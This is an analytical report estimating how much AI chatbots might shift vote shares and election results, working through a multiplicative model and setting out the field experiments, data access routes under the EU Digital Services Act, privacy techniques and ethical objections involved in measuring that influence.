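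People's stated likelihood of voting can differ from their actual turnout, but turnout seems easier to change than vote choice. The canvassers who had so little effect on candidate choice in 2016 raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two percentage points. Suppose chatbots raised turnout by two points among the 8% of adults who use them for election information, and that these users favour Ortiz over Shaw by 60 to 40. The extra voters would equal 0.16% of all adults, and Ortiz's lead would grow by about 0.03% of all adults, even if the chatbots were unslanted and changed nobody's choice of candidate.

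### Voting advice applications

Voting advice applications resemble ordinary chatbots more than canvassers do, because voters choose to use them to find the party that suits them. They also reach many people. Before the 2017 Dutch election, voters used one called Stemwijzer 6.8 million times, some of them more than once, in a country with 12.9 million eligible voters.

*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, by Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. Across all the studies, the odds ratio for a change in vote choice was 1.44. This is the users' odds of switching parties (the number who switch divided by the number who don't) divided by the non-users' odds. If 20 in every hundred non-users switched, about 26 in every hundred users would.

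Most of those studies compared people who had used an application with people who had not. In the experiments, which randomly assigned people to use an application or encouraged them to, the ratio was only 1.04, or about 21 switchers in every hundred. The plausible range was 0.87 to 1.25, or 18 to 24 in every hundred. The pattern was similar for turnout. The ratio was 1.87 overall and 1.24 in the experiments, and the experimental figure could be due to chance.

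The most likely explanation is that people who seek out voting advice differ from those who don't. They are more engaged in politics, so they were more likely to vote anyway, and they may have been less sure of their choice. The same will be true of chatbot users. If a survey finds that they switched parties more often than other voters, most of the difference may have other causes than the chatbots. The experiments also have weaknesses. They were few and fairly small, and people who use an application because a researcher asked them to may react differently from people who sought one out.

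Real effects may not last. University of Exeter's *Influence of voting advice web tools is limited during elections* describes a randomised experiment around Istanbul's 2019 local elections. A voting advice application changed which candidate people preferred, mainly among centrists, but the effect wore off within two months.

### Changes that cancel out

An odds ratio for switching doesn't show which party gains, and switches in opposite directions cancel out. This may have happened in Switzerland, where cantons introduced the voting advice application smartvote at different times, so researchers could compare election results with and without it. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) found that voters split their ballots between parties more often after smartvote was introduced. Turnout didn't change, and no particular party seemed to benefit.

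Chatbots' effects might cancel out less, because a widely used chatbot can make the same error with everyone who asks. If German voters all followed the advice that Atkinson and Saproza got from Gemini, the extra switches would add up in the AfD's favour.

Opposing messages can also cancel each other out for a single voter because, as Vargiu and Nai point out, real campaigns contain many contrasting messages that compete for attention.

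Kalla and Broockman conclude that campaign contact itself had almost no average effect. Replies from rival campaigns don't explain the weak results, because those campaigns didn't know which voters were in the experiments' control groups and so couldn't have aimed their replies only at the people who had been contacted. Both groups heard roughly the same rival messages, so any effect of the extra contact should still have shown up as a difference between them. With chatbots, opposite shifts among voters would cancel out, which would reduce the net effect further, in addition to any similar weakness in the contact itself.

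### Building the estimate

The links can be combined in one formula for the change in a party's share of the vote:

$$\Delta V = u \times b \times a \times r \times k$$

Here $u$ is the share of voters who see a chatbot answer relevant to their vote. The net slant of those answers, $b$, is 1 if every answer fully favours the party, −1 if every answer fully favours its opponents and 0 if the answers balance. If 60% of answers favour Ortiz, 30% favour Shaw and 10% favour neither, $b$ is 0.3 for Ortiz.

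The next factor, $a$, is how many more points a one-sided answer moves the average reader on a preference scale from 0 to 100 than her usual source would have. The factor $r$ is the fraction of that movement that lasts until she votes, and $k$ is how much each remaining point raises her probability of voting for the party.

A low case and a high case show how widely the answer can vary:

| Input | Low case | High case | Where the values come from |
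|---|---|---|---|
| $u$, voters exposed | 0.07 | 0.13 | Measured, in Scottish and British surveys |
| $b$, net slant | 0.3 | 1 | Assumed |
| $a$, extra shift in scale points | 3 | 10 | Assumed, within the range of persuasion experiments; the deduction for the usual source is unmeasured |
| $r$, part that lasts | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 measured after a month, for policy opinions; 1 assumed |
| $k$, vote probability per scale point | 0.005 | 0.01 | Close to values measured for stated votes; assumed to hold for real ones |
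| Change in vote share | 0.013 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points | Calculated |

In the low case, 7,000 of every 100,000 voters see a relevant answer. The answers move them by an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points towards the party, and 0.36 points remain when they vote. Each point is worth half a percentage point of probability, so the average exposed voter becomes 0.18 percentage points more likely to vote for the party. Across 7,000 people that is about 13 votes:

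$$0.07 \times 0.3 \times 3 \times 0.4 \times 0.005 = 0.000126$$

In the high case, 13,000 voters see answers that all favour the same party, move 10 points and keep the whole change. Each becomes 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the party, which yields 1,300 votes:

$$0.13 \times 1 \times 10 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 0.013$$

If voters' ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved up by one point, one voter in a hundred would cross the midpoint, so $k$ would be 0.01. Lin and colleagues' experiments allow a rough check because they measured ratings and stated votes in the same people. Dividing the gaps in stated votes by the gaps in ratings gives a $k$ of about 0.008 to 0.011 in the United States, 0.008 to 0.010 in Canada and 0.006 to 0.010 in the first round in Poland. The low case uses 0.005, slightly below all of these, to allow for people who vote differently from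 how they told researchers they would.

### Why the two cases differ a hundredfold

No input differs by much more than a factor of three between the cases. But the inputs multiply, and so do their uncertainties:

$$1.9 \times 3.3 \times 3.3 \times 2.5 \times 2 \approx 103$$

Together, the net slant and the size of the shift account for a factor of 11 in the range, and everything else accounts for a factor of 9. Better data on what chatbots answer and how far those answers move people would therefore narrow the range more than better surveys of how many voters ask chatbots.

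The high case is hard to believe for ordinary assistants because it requires every answer from every chatbot to favour the same party as strongly as a chatbot in a persuasion experiment would. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* measured the lean of five newer models on real users' questions, and its results would make $b$ about 0.07 for Grok and 0.24 for the most slanted model. Gemini's roughly ten extra AfD recommendations per hundred correspond to a $b$ of about 0.1. Compared with these values, even the low case's 0.3 seems too high.

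The 10-point shift is also too large for a national election. Even in Canada and Poland, one chatbot moved people by only about 5 points. Using 5 and 0.24 in the high case cuts the result from 1.3 points to about 0.16.

A deeper problem with the high case is that it sets $a$ to 10 and $r$ to 1 together. A changed opinion lasts in full only if the voter asks the model just before voting, and by then campaign messages in general elections had stopped working. The high case therefore assumes an effect as strong as early persuasion and as lasting as late persuasion, which Kalla and Broockman found in hardly any campaigns.

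An estimate for an American presidential election comes out near the low case. If 8% of voters are exposed, the net slant is 0.24, the shift from one campaigning chatbot is 1.5 points, a third of that shift lasts, and $k$ is 0.01, the party gains about 0.01 percentage points. This estimate does not adjust for what voters would have learned elsewhere.

For a campaign's own chatbot, $b$ is 1 by design but $u$ is tiny. Chen and colleagues showed a Facebook-style advertisement for a chatbot to 8,253 people, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. They estimate that a campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04% of the people reached, if it reached 130 million American adults, got the same response rate and kept the whole experimental effect.

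The true effect could fall outside the range between the low and high cases. It could be smaller than the low case because the experiment where leaning models behaved naturally found no detectable effect on people, and if $a$ is zero the whole product is zero. It could be larger than the high case because several times as many voters could read AI summaries above their search results as ask a chatbot. If half of all voters were exposed and the other inputs stayed at their low values, the gain would be 0.09 points. The experiments also measured only single conversations, and nobody knows the combined effect of a year of them. Kalla and Broockman raise a similar possibility for campaigns, that many contacts might matter together even if each has an effect too small to detect.

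### Averages can mislead

Because trust affects how far people move, $a$ has to be an average over the voters who see the answers. Suppose 40% of them trust chatbots and move 6 points, while the other 60% move 1 point. The average is 3 points, the value used in the low case.

Even a correct average can give the wrong answer if the factors are correlated, meaning that voters who are high on one tend to be high or low on another. Suppose that the 40% who trust chatbots also ask them openly for recommendations and get answers with a net slant of 0.6, while the others only check facts and get answers with a slant of 0.1. The average slant is still 0.3, and the average shift is still 3, so multiplying the averages gives 0.9 points. But the real average movement is

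$$(0.4 \times 0.6 \times 6) + (0.6 \times 0.1 \times 1) = 1.5$$

The low case would then rise from 0.013 to about 0.021 percentage points. If instead the trusting voters got balanced answers and the sceptics got answers with a slant of 0.5, the average slant would again be 0.3, but people would move by only 0.3 points on average, and the estimate would fall to about 0.004.

Some of these correlations surely exist. Younger people ask chatbots questions more often and, in the Polish data, their opinions also shifted more, which would make the simple product too low. Undecided voters were less likely than committed partisans to expect to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, which would make the product too high.

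The most important correlation may come from chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. If half of the exposed voters already support Ortiz and get answers with a slant of 0.6 in his favour, while the other half support Shaw and get balanced answers, the average slant is 0.3 towards Ortiz and the formula predicts a gain for him. But the slanted answers all went to people who already supported him, so he gains almost nothing, except perhaps from supporters who would otherwise have changed their minds or stayed at home.

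The remedy is to do the calculation separately for each group of similar voters and add up the results:

$$\Delta V = \sum_g u_g\, b_g\, a_g\, r_g\, k_g$$

Here $u_g$ is the share of all voters who belong to group $g$ and see a relevant answer. The groups would need to separate people at least by party, trust and how firmly they had already decided. This only works if the inputs were measured in the same groups, and most current measurements come from different people in different countries.

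### When a shift decides an election

When voters switch directly between two candidates, the margin moves by twice the change in vote share. If Ortiz and Shaw are level at 50% and 1.3% of voters switch from Shaw to Ortiz, he leads by 51.3 to 48.7, a margin of 2.6 points. In the low case, the margin moves by about 0.025 points.

A shift changes the winner if it favours the candidate who would otherwise have lost and moves the margin by more than they would have lost by. Suppose, for illustration, that margins in a large set of races are spread evenly from a 20-point win for Shaw's party to a 20-point win for Ortiz's. In the low case, a shift towards Ortiz's party would flip the races that Shaw's party would otherwise have won by less than 0.025 points, or about one race in 1,600. In the high case, it would flip about one in 15.

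The low case would very occasionally be enough to decide a very important election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Shifting the margin by 0.025 points would have moved it by about 1,500 votes. But in a contest that close, a rainstorm or a badly designed ballot could also have decided the result, so it would be odd to single out a chatbot as the cause. In the high case, a tool that could regularly move margins by 2.6 points would matter more than most of what campaigns do.

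The effect on an election also depends on where the voters who changed their minds live, which a national average does not show. A thousand extra votes might decide a marginal district but would not change the result in a safe one. Surveys of chatbot use rarely have enough respondents to show how many users live in marginal districts.

### Races with little coverage

Most of the evidence that persuasion fails comes from elections with party labels and plenty of news. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in elections without them. Campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but it came from only seven estimates and its plausible range just included zero.

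One of their experiments shows the contrast within a single election. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then gave them a leaflet that also covered a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court. The conversations had no detectable effect on the presidential or Senate race. The leaflet alone seems to have raised support for the endorsed judge by about 9 points, though the true effect could be anywhere from 1 to 17 points, and some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

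A school board or judicial race could raise several inputs to the formula at once. Without a party label to guide her, a voter can change her opinion a lot after learning a few facts, and she may start near the middle of the scale, where each point of change is more likely to affect her vote. She might have learned nothing from her usual source, which leaves little to subtract from the chatbot's effect. She may ask with the ballot in front of her, so the effect has no time to fade. She will also see few competing messages.

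The slant is harder to predict because it may depend on which candidate has put more online. Suppose 10% of voters in a school board race ask a chatbot about it, the net slant is 0.5, the shift is 10 points and lasts in full, and $k$ is 0.01. One candidate's share then rises by 0.5 percentage points. If 10,000 votes are cast, that candidate gains 50 votes and the margin moves by 100. These inputs are all guesses, and the 10% is especially uncertain because no survey has measured how many people use chatbots for local races.

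The gains in such races might not favour either party. Yamil Velez expects chatbots to help the candidates with the most local publicity, who may be Democrats in one town and Republicans in the next. The estimated effect on each party's national vote share would then be close to zero, even if chatbots had changed the winners of dozens of local elections.

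## The studies and data that would measure the influence

Nobody seems to have followed voters from a chatbot's answer to their votes in a real election. Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour "remain extremely sparse", and that is still true. Part of the problem is that developers hold the conversations, election offices hold the turnout records, and only voters know whom they chose.

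### The missing data

The estimate multiplies the share of voters exposed ($u$), the net slant of the answers ($b$), the extra shift in opinion ($a$), the fraction of that shift that lasts ($r$), and the change in vote probability per point on the opinion scale ($k$).

| Missing data | Who holds it | Part of the estimate it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with election-related conversations, by week and region | Developers, though they don't know which users can vote | $u$, and how long an effect has to fade ($r$) |
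| Election conversations per person | Developers; users, for their own accounts | $u$, by turning counts of conversations into counts of people |
| Question asked | Developers and users | $u$ (whether it bears on the vote) and $b$ |
| Answer given and its slant | Developers and users hold the answer; researchers have to score the slant | $b$ |
| Model version | Developers; users, in their exported histories | $b$ on the day the voter asked |
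| Trust before and after the conversation | Nobody, until a survey asks | $a$, for each level of trust |
| Other sources used | Voters; partly their browser histories | $a$, through the deduction for the usual source |
| Turnout | Election offices, in countries that keep usable records | $u$ among people who vote, and any effect on turnout |
| Reported vote | Voters, when a survey asks them | $k$, and a check on the whole product |

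Developers count accounts, which don't match voters one to one, because one voter may use three chatbots and a couple may share a subscription. Researchers also need a record of the answer the voter saw, because the same question may get a different answer a month later.

These data are worth much more if they describe the same people, because exposure, trust and slant may be correlated.

### Inviting voters at random

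In an encouragement design, researchers randomly invite some people to use a tool, then compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not. To study voting, they could recruit voters a month before an election, record their preferences, and send a random half of them a short guide to researching the ballot with ChatGPT. The other half could still use ChatGPT. After the election, the researchers would ask everyone how they voted.

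Suppose 10% of the uninvited group and 30% of the invited group ask a chatbot about the election, so the invitation raises use by 20 percentage points. If asking makes a voter 2 points more likely to choose Ortiz over Shaw, his share should be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points higher in the invited group. Researchers would divide that 0.4-point difference in votes by the 20-point difference in use to recover the 2-point effect.

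The comparison has to include invited people who ignored the invitation. Leaving them out would repeat the problem that undermined most studies of voting advice applications, in which users differed from non-users before they opened the tool.

Unlike most of the laboratory experiments, this design deals with substitution automatically, because uninvited voters do whatever they would have done anyway.

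The result applies only to people who asked a chatbot because of the invitation. It does not cover Rikki Powers, who consulted Claude without being asked to, or someone who would refuse whatever the invitation offered. The method also fails if the invitation itself affects votes. A message about researching the ballot reminds people that an election is coming, so the uninvited group should get an equally prominent reminder that doesn't mention chatbots.

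### How many people it would take

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the share voting for the candidate and $d$ is the difference to detect, both written as fractions. The term $p(1-p)$ measures how much individual votes vary and is largest when the race is even. With the factor of 16, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference.

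With an even race and a difference of 0.4 percentage points, the calculation is

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.004^2} = 250{,}000$$

The study would therefore need half a million people in total. The number is so large because $d$ is squared, so halving the difference quadruples the sample.

Knowing how people voted last time helps a lot. Much of the random difference between two groups comes from one of them happening to contain more of Ortiz's party's usual supporters. If researchers record past votes before sending the invitations, they can compare invited with uninvited people among his party's past voters, do the same among Shaw's, and combine the results. Suppose half the sample voted for each party last time and 95% of each half will do so again. Within each half, $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475 instead of 0.25:

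$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.0475}{0.004^2} = 47{,}500$$

That is less than a fifth of the original number. If only 80% stay loyal, each group needs 160,000 people. Past votes for a party would help much less in a primary or a school board race.

The table uses the same assumptions, with 95% loyalty in the last column.

| Effect on a user's vote (percentage points) | Rise in use from the invitation (percentage points) | Difference to detect (percentage points) | People per group, past votes unknown | People per group, past votes known |
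|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1.0 | 40,000 | 7,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.8 | 62,500 | about 12,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 250,000 | 47,500 |
| 0.12 | 20 | 0.024 | about 69 million | about 13 million |

The last row uses the effect per exposed voter implied by the earlier estimate for an American presidential election. If that estimate is about right, no feasible encouragement design could detect the effect. A study with 10,000 people per group and known past votes would have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 4.4 points on users. A null result from such a study would be evidence against claims that chatbots have larger effects, but it couldn't distinguish a small effect from none.

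How a study invites people to use a chatbot matters as much as its sample. Under 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement for a chatbot used it. At that rate, a study without data on past votes would need about 130 million people per group to detect a 2-point effect. Researchers would have to pay people to use the chatbot, or at least walk them through a first conversation.

The comparison would also miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Researchers could look for opposite effects among groups chosen in advance, such as each party's past supporters, but each group would need its own large sample.

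### Why nobody can look up the votes

A validated vote is one confirmed in official records, which show whether a person voted but never which candidate they chose. A state's voter file could show researchers that Ellen voted, but they would have to ask her whether she voted for Ortiz.

Honest mistakes in reporting votes make an effect look smaller. If 5% of each candidate's voters name the wrong candidate, a 0.4-point difference shrinks to 0.36, and the sample needed to detect it grows by about 23%. A bias that differs between the groups is worse, because a larger sample does not remove it. Invited people may guess that the study is about chatbots and report the vote they think the researchers expect, or they may be more likely to answer the final survey if the chatbot helped them.

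Official results record real votes, but only as totals, usually for each precinct, the area that shares a polling place or a ballot count. If a candidate gains 12 votes in a precinct where 90 people asked a chatbot about the election, the totals can't show whether those 90 people were responsible. To use official results in an experiment, researchers therefore have to randomise whole precincts.

The same formula gives the number of precincts, with the variation in precinct results replacing $p(1-p)$. Suppose 8% of a precinct's voters ask a chatbot, and a change to its answers makes each of them 2 points more likely to choose Ortiz, which raises his share by 0.16 points. If precinct results typically differ by 3 points from what past elections would predict (an invented figure), each group needs 16 × 3² / 0.16², or about 5,600 precincts. The United States has far more than that. The main obstacle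 is delivering different answers to neighbouring precincts, which only a developer could do at this scale, and only with users' home addresses.

### Experiments by the developer

A developer can randomise what millions of users see without recruiting participants. It could end its election answers with links to the candidates' websites for half its users, or release an updated model to half of them a month before the rest. Companies routinely run such comparisons, called A/B tests, to choose between versions of a product.

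These experiments are best for measuring the effect of a particular feature of the answers, such as giving each candidate equal space. They can't measure the chatbot's whole influence, because both groups have access to it. To measure that, the developer would have to switch off election answers for a random group of users, but some of them would ask another company's chatbot instead.

The developer also doesn't know how its users voted. It could survey a random sample of them or, in the United States, match accounts to voter files, which show whether a person voted but not for whom. In 2010, Facebook showed reminders to vote to about 61 million American users, and researchers matched some of those users to public voting records to measure the effect on turnout.

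Turnout would also be the easiest outcome for a chatbot company to measure. OpenAI announced on October 20, 2026, that ChatGPT was showing US users registration deadlines and polling places compiled by Democracy Works, an organisation that works with election officials. If OpenAI had introduced this in randomly chosen counties first, anyone could have compared their official turnout with that of the remaining counties, which a nationwide launch doesn't allow.

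### Panels with donated histories

In a voter panel, researchers interview the same people several times. If the participants also donate their chat histories, researchers can see what a voter asked, what the chatbot replied and how her stated preference changed between interviews. No other method provides as much of the data listed in the table for the same person.

ChatGPT users can already export their chat histories, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a website that collects these exports. The files contain the user's messages, the replies, the time of each message and the model used. People who donated their histories then completed a survey about their chatbot use and background. A study of voting could add interviews before and after the conversations, which would ask people about their trust in the chatbot, their other sources of information and their votes.

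*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a larger collection, in which 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated 202,590 conversations, or about 162 each. The donors came through Clickworker, an online platform for paid tasks, and the survey recorded only their age, gender and country. The researchers used software to replace details such as names and places with generic labels. This protects the donors, but in an election study it could also delete the candidates and the constituency, so researchers would need to code those details first.

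A panel has to be large to include many people with useful chat histories to donate. At Pew's rate of 8%, 10,000 American adults would include about 800 who asked chatbots about the election. If a quarter of them agreed to donate (a guess), researchers would have 200 histories.

Those 200 might also be unusual. Someone who has asked a chatbot about a divorce and a rash as well as a ballot measure may refuse to share their whole chat history just so that researchers can study the ballot question. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) asked people whether they would give access to their chatbot conversations in return for personalised answers or a $200 subscription. If a panel asked all its members such questions, researchers could at least compare those who would share their conversations with those who wouldn't.

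Even complete chat histories can't prove influence. A voter might ask about rent control on Monday, get an answer that favours Ortiz and support him by Friday, but she may have asked because she was already moving towards him. A panel would provide much stronger evidence if researchers also randomly invited some of its members to use a chatbot. They could use the histories to check whether people followed the invitation and what they read, then compare the votes of invited and uninvited members to see whether the invitation changed them.

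### Outages and model changes

Events that researchers don't control can sometimes stand in for an experiment. If ChatGPT stopped working on the evening before an election, voters who had planned to ask it that evening would have to do without it.

An outage usually affects every region at once, so it leaves no comparable group with normal service. Researchers could check whether votes changed more in places with many ChatGPT users, but those places differ from others in age, education and much else. Users can also switch to Gemini or Claude within a minute. Italy had a longer interruption in 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The region of Friuli Venezia Giulia voted during those weeks, but few people asked chatbots about politics then, and one regional election could hardly have revealed an effect.

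Changes to a model are more promising because they alter its answers but leave usage mostly unchanged. Cen and colleagues found sudden jumps in models' election answers in 2024. If a jump made a chatbot's answers more favourable to Ortiz, researchers could compare people who asked shortly before and shortly after it. Zu used this approach around the 2024 presidential result, with users outside the United States as a check on other causes.

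To test whether a change in a chatbot's answers affected votes, researchers could use a rival chatbot's users as a comparison group, since campaign news would reach them too. They could also check people who had voted before the change. The new answers can't have affected those votes, so any apparent effect among them would have another cause. The study would measure only the difference between two versions of one model, which might be far too small to detect. It would also require knowing exactly when the answers changed, and developers don't announce every update.

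### The Facebook and Instagram precedent

Meta and outside academics have already collaborated on one large study of social media and an election. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to run experiments that the academics had helped design, with Facebook and Instagram users who consented. In one experiment, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published in 2024, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts in exchange for payment. A random group stayed off for the six weeks before the election, while the rest stayed off for only one week.

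Leaving the platforms had almost no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. Staying off Facebook may have reduced reported votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. The study had almost 20,000 participants and a treatment far stronger than an invitation, but it still could not determine whether votes had changed.

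A chatbot company could copy the design by paying people to give up its chatbot for six weeks, but people who use it for work would want a lot of money. Asking volunteers to let the company switch off only the chatbot's election answers would be cheaper.

The collaboration also shows the limits of research that depends on a company's cooperation. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and Michael Wagner, the academic appointed to observe the project, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had used emergency measures against misinformation during the study period, so the results of its news feed experiments might not apply to the ordinary feed. A chatbot study would face the same problem if the developer tightened its election safeguards during the study.

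### What European law now offers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives approved academics, called vetted researchers, a legal right to request these companies' unpublished data under some conditions. They must need the data to study a "systemic risk" to the EU, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists negative effects on electoral processes among those risks.

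The law now covers ChatGPT, at least in part. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under these rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini app had not been designated at that point, so the right of access applies to one chatbot out of several. The extra duties apply from January 2027.

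It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is based on 159.1 million European users of ChatGPT's search function, and that many conversations involve no web search. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and extends the Commission's investigative powers to "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. If it doesn't, researchers might get only the conversations in which ChatGPT looked up a candidate, but a study of slant would also need those in which it answered from its training.

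The data on offer are otherwise close to what the estimate needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of data researchers can request, including records of the content individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations and A/B test results. A company can't refuse simply because the data are commercially valuable, although the regulator may then require tighter security. Applicants also have to justify requesting data they could get elsewhere. OpenAI or a regulator might argue that users can donate their histories, and researchers could reply that donors aren't representative.

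So far, the procedure has produced very little. Applications opened in late October 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 by May 19, 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained data. In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026) reported from a Hamburg conference that regulators still had not approved any application. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, but the group's announcement, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, describes only a request.

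DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is an account by researchers who requested TikTok data on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused their request almost four months later because they had not met five of the seven criteria, including proof of their status and of their independence from commercial interests. Two of the team had taken part in a trial of the procedure, so inexperience does little to explain the refusal.

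The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would also decide on requests for ChatGPT data, because OpenAI's European business is in Ireland. The target for a decision is 80 working days, so researchers who apply in early January 2027 may not get one until late April, around the time France elects its president. They could still request records of earlier conversations if OpenAI had kept them.

Even a successful request would not provide all the data an estimate needs. Researchers outside Europe can apply, but only to study risks within the EU, so the law does not give access to data on American voters. It covers data that a company already holds and does not require the company to run an experiment. OpenAI also doesn't know how its users voted, so researchers would have to link its records to a survey, with the users' consent.

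### Counts that reveal no individual

Developers could publish some of the missing data without anyone reading a conversation. A developer could run a classifier over its logs and report how many people in each region had at least one election-related conversation each week, and how many such conversations they had on average. Anthropic's monthly topic shares by US state come closest, but they count conversations instead of people.

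Publishing small counts carries a risk. If the figure for a rural county rises from 3 to 4 in the week a new resident arrives, a neighbour could guess who asked. Differential privacy, a standard technique, reduces this risk by adding a random number to each count before release. A setting called $\varepsilon$ controls how much one person's data can affect what is published. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one user changes the probability of any published result by at most about 10%. If each user appears in only one count, the typical size of the random number is

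$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1.41}{0.1} \approx 14$$

An error of 14 hardly matters if 4,000 people in a state asked about its Senate race, but it makes a count of 12 in a small county useless. A developer could therefore publish accurate weekly figures for states and large cities, but not for a school district. The privacy loss also adds up over repeated releases. Ten weekly releases at an epsilon of 0.1 are equivalent to one release at 1.0, which lets one person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.7.

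These counts would improve only the estimate of $u$, but they would cost little compared with any of the experiments. A company can publish them without a partner, a legal request or a survey.

### Objections to experimenting on voters

An experiment that measures influence on votes may also change votes. A study large enough to detect the effect could decide a close race, which would affect everyone the winner governs. In the example with 250,000 invited voters, the expected gain for Ortiz is 0.4% of them, or 1,000 votes, nearly twice George W. Bush's margin in Florida in 2000.

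Researchers can reduce this risk by spreading the sample over many states and avoiding close contests. Recording past votes also helps, because a study with 47,500 people per group would shift only about 190 votes. Researchers could also invite people to use an assistant that hasn't been told to take sides, although this can still help one candidate if the assistant's answers or the facts favor that candidate.

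Consent is hard to obtain for an experiment during a real election, because it can affect other voters and the candidates, who can't agree to take part as participants do. In 2014, political scientists from Stanford and Dartmouth sent about 100,000 Montana voters a leaflet that carried the state seal and placed the candidates in a nonpartisan judicial race on an ideological scale. The state complained, and the presidents of both universities apologised. The American Political Science Association later advised that researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of political processes without the consent of the people they directly engage.

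Defenders of field experiments reply that campaigns, newspapers and companies constantly try to influence voters without asking permission. That argument is weak on its own, since a researcher's conduct doesn't become acceptable because a campaign's is worse. It is more convincing when the contact would have happened anyway, as in most of the campaign experiments that Kalla and Broockman combined. Similarly, a developer about to release a new model could release it to a random half of its users first, and so learn something from a change it was already going to make.

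Some study designs require researchers to deceive participants, or at least to withhold information from them. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its members, which caused an outcry when it became public in 2025. A study of ordinary assistants needs little secrecy, because participants can know that they are using a chatbot and that the study concerns the election. Telling them exactly what the researchers expect could still affect their answers.

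The privacy objection applies even to studies that only observe people. Chat histories cover far more than politics and often include details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. *Bowling with ChatGPT* left out the file with donors' profiles but warned that the conversations might still identify the donors. A file linking such histories to names, turnout records and reported votes would be among the most sensitive a social scientist could hold, and European law gives data on political opinions special protection.

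The usual way to lower the risk of a leak is to avoid keeping all the data in one file, though this limits the research somewhat. Researchers can work on a secure system that lets them export results but not conversations, and EU rules allow regulators to require such a system. Software on the donor's own computer could instead score each conversation for topic and slant and send only the scores. Donors could also delete conversations before sharing the rest, though the deleted ones might reveal the most about influence.

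Experiments by developers are also worrying because a company that randomises the slant of its answers and measures the effect on votes learns how to swing an election, whatever its motive. It would help if outsiders controlled the data and the results were published, but the company would still have that knowledge. This seems a good reason for developers never to add slant for a study, and to test only changes meant to make answers more accurate or balanced. The worry applies much less to studies that pay volunteers to try an assistant that is already free to everyone.
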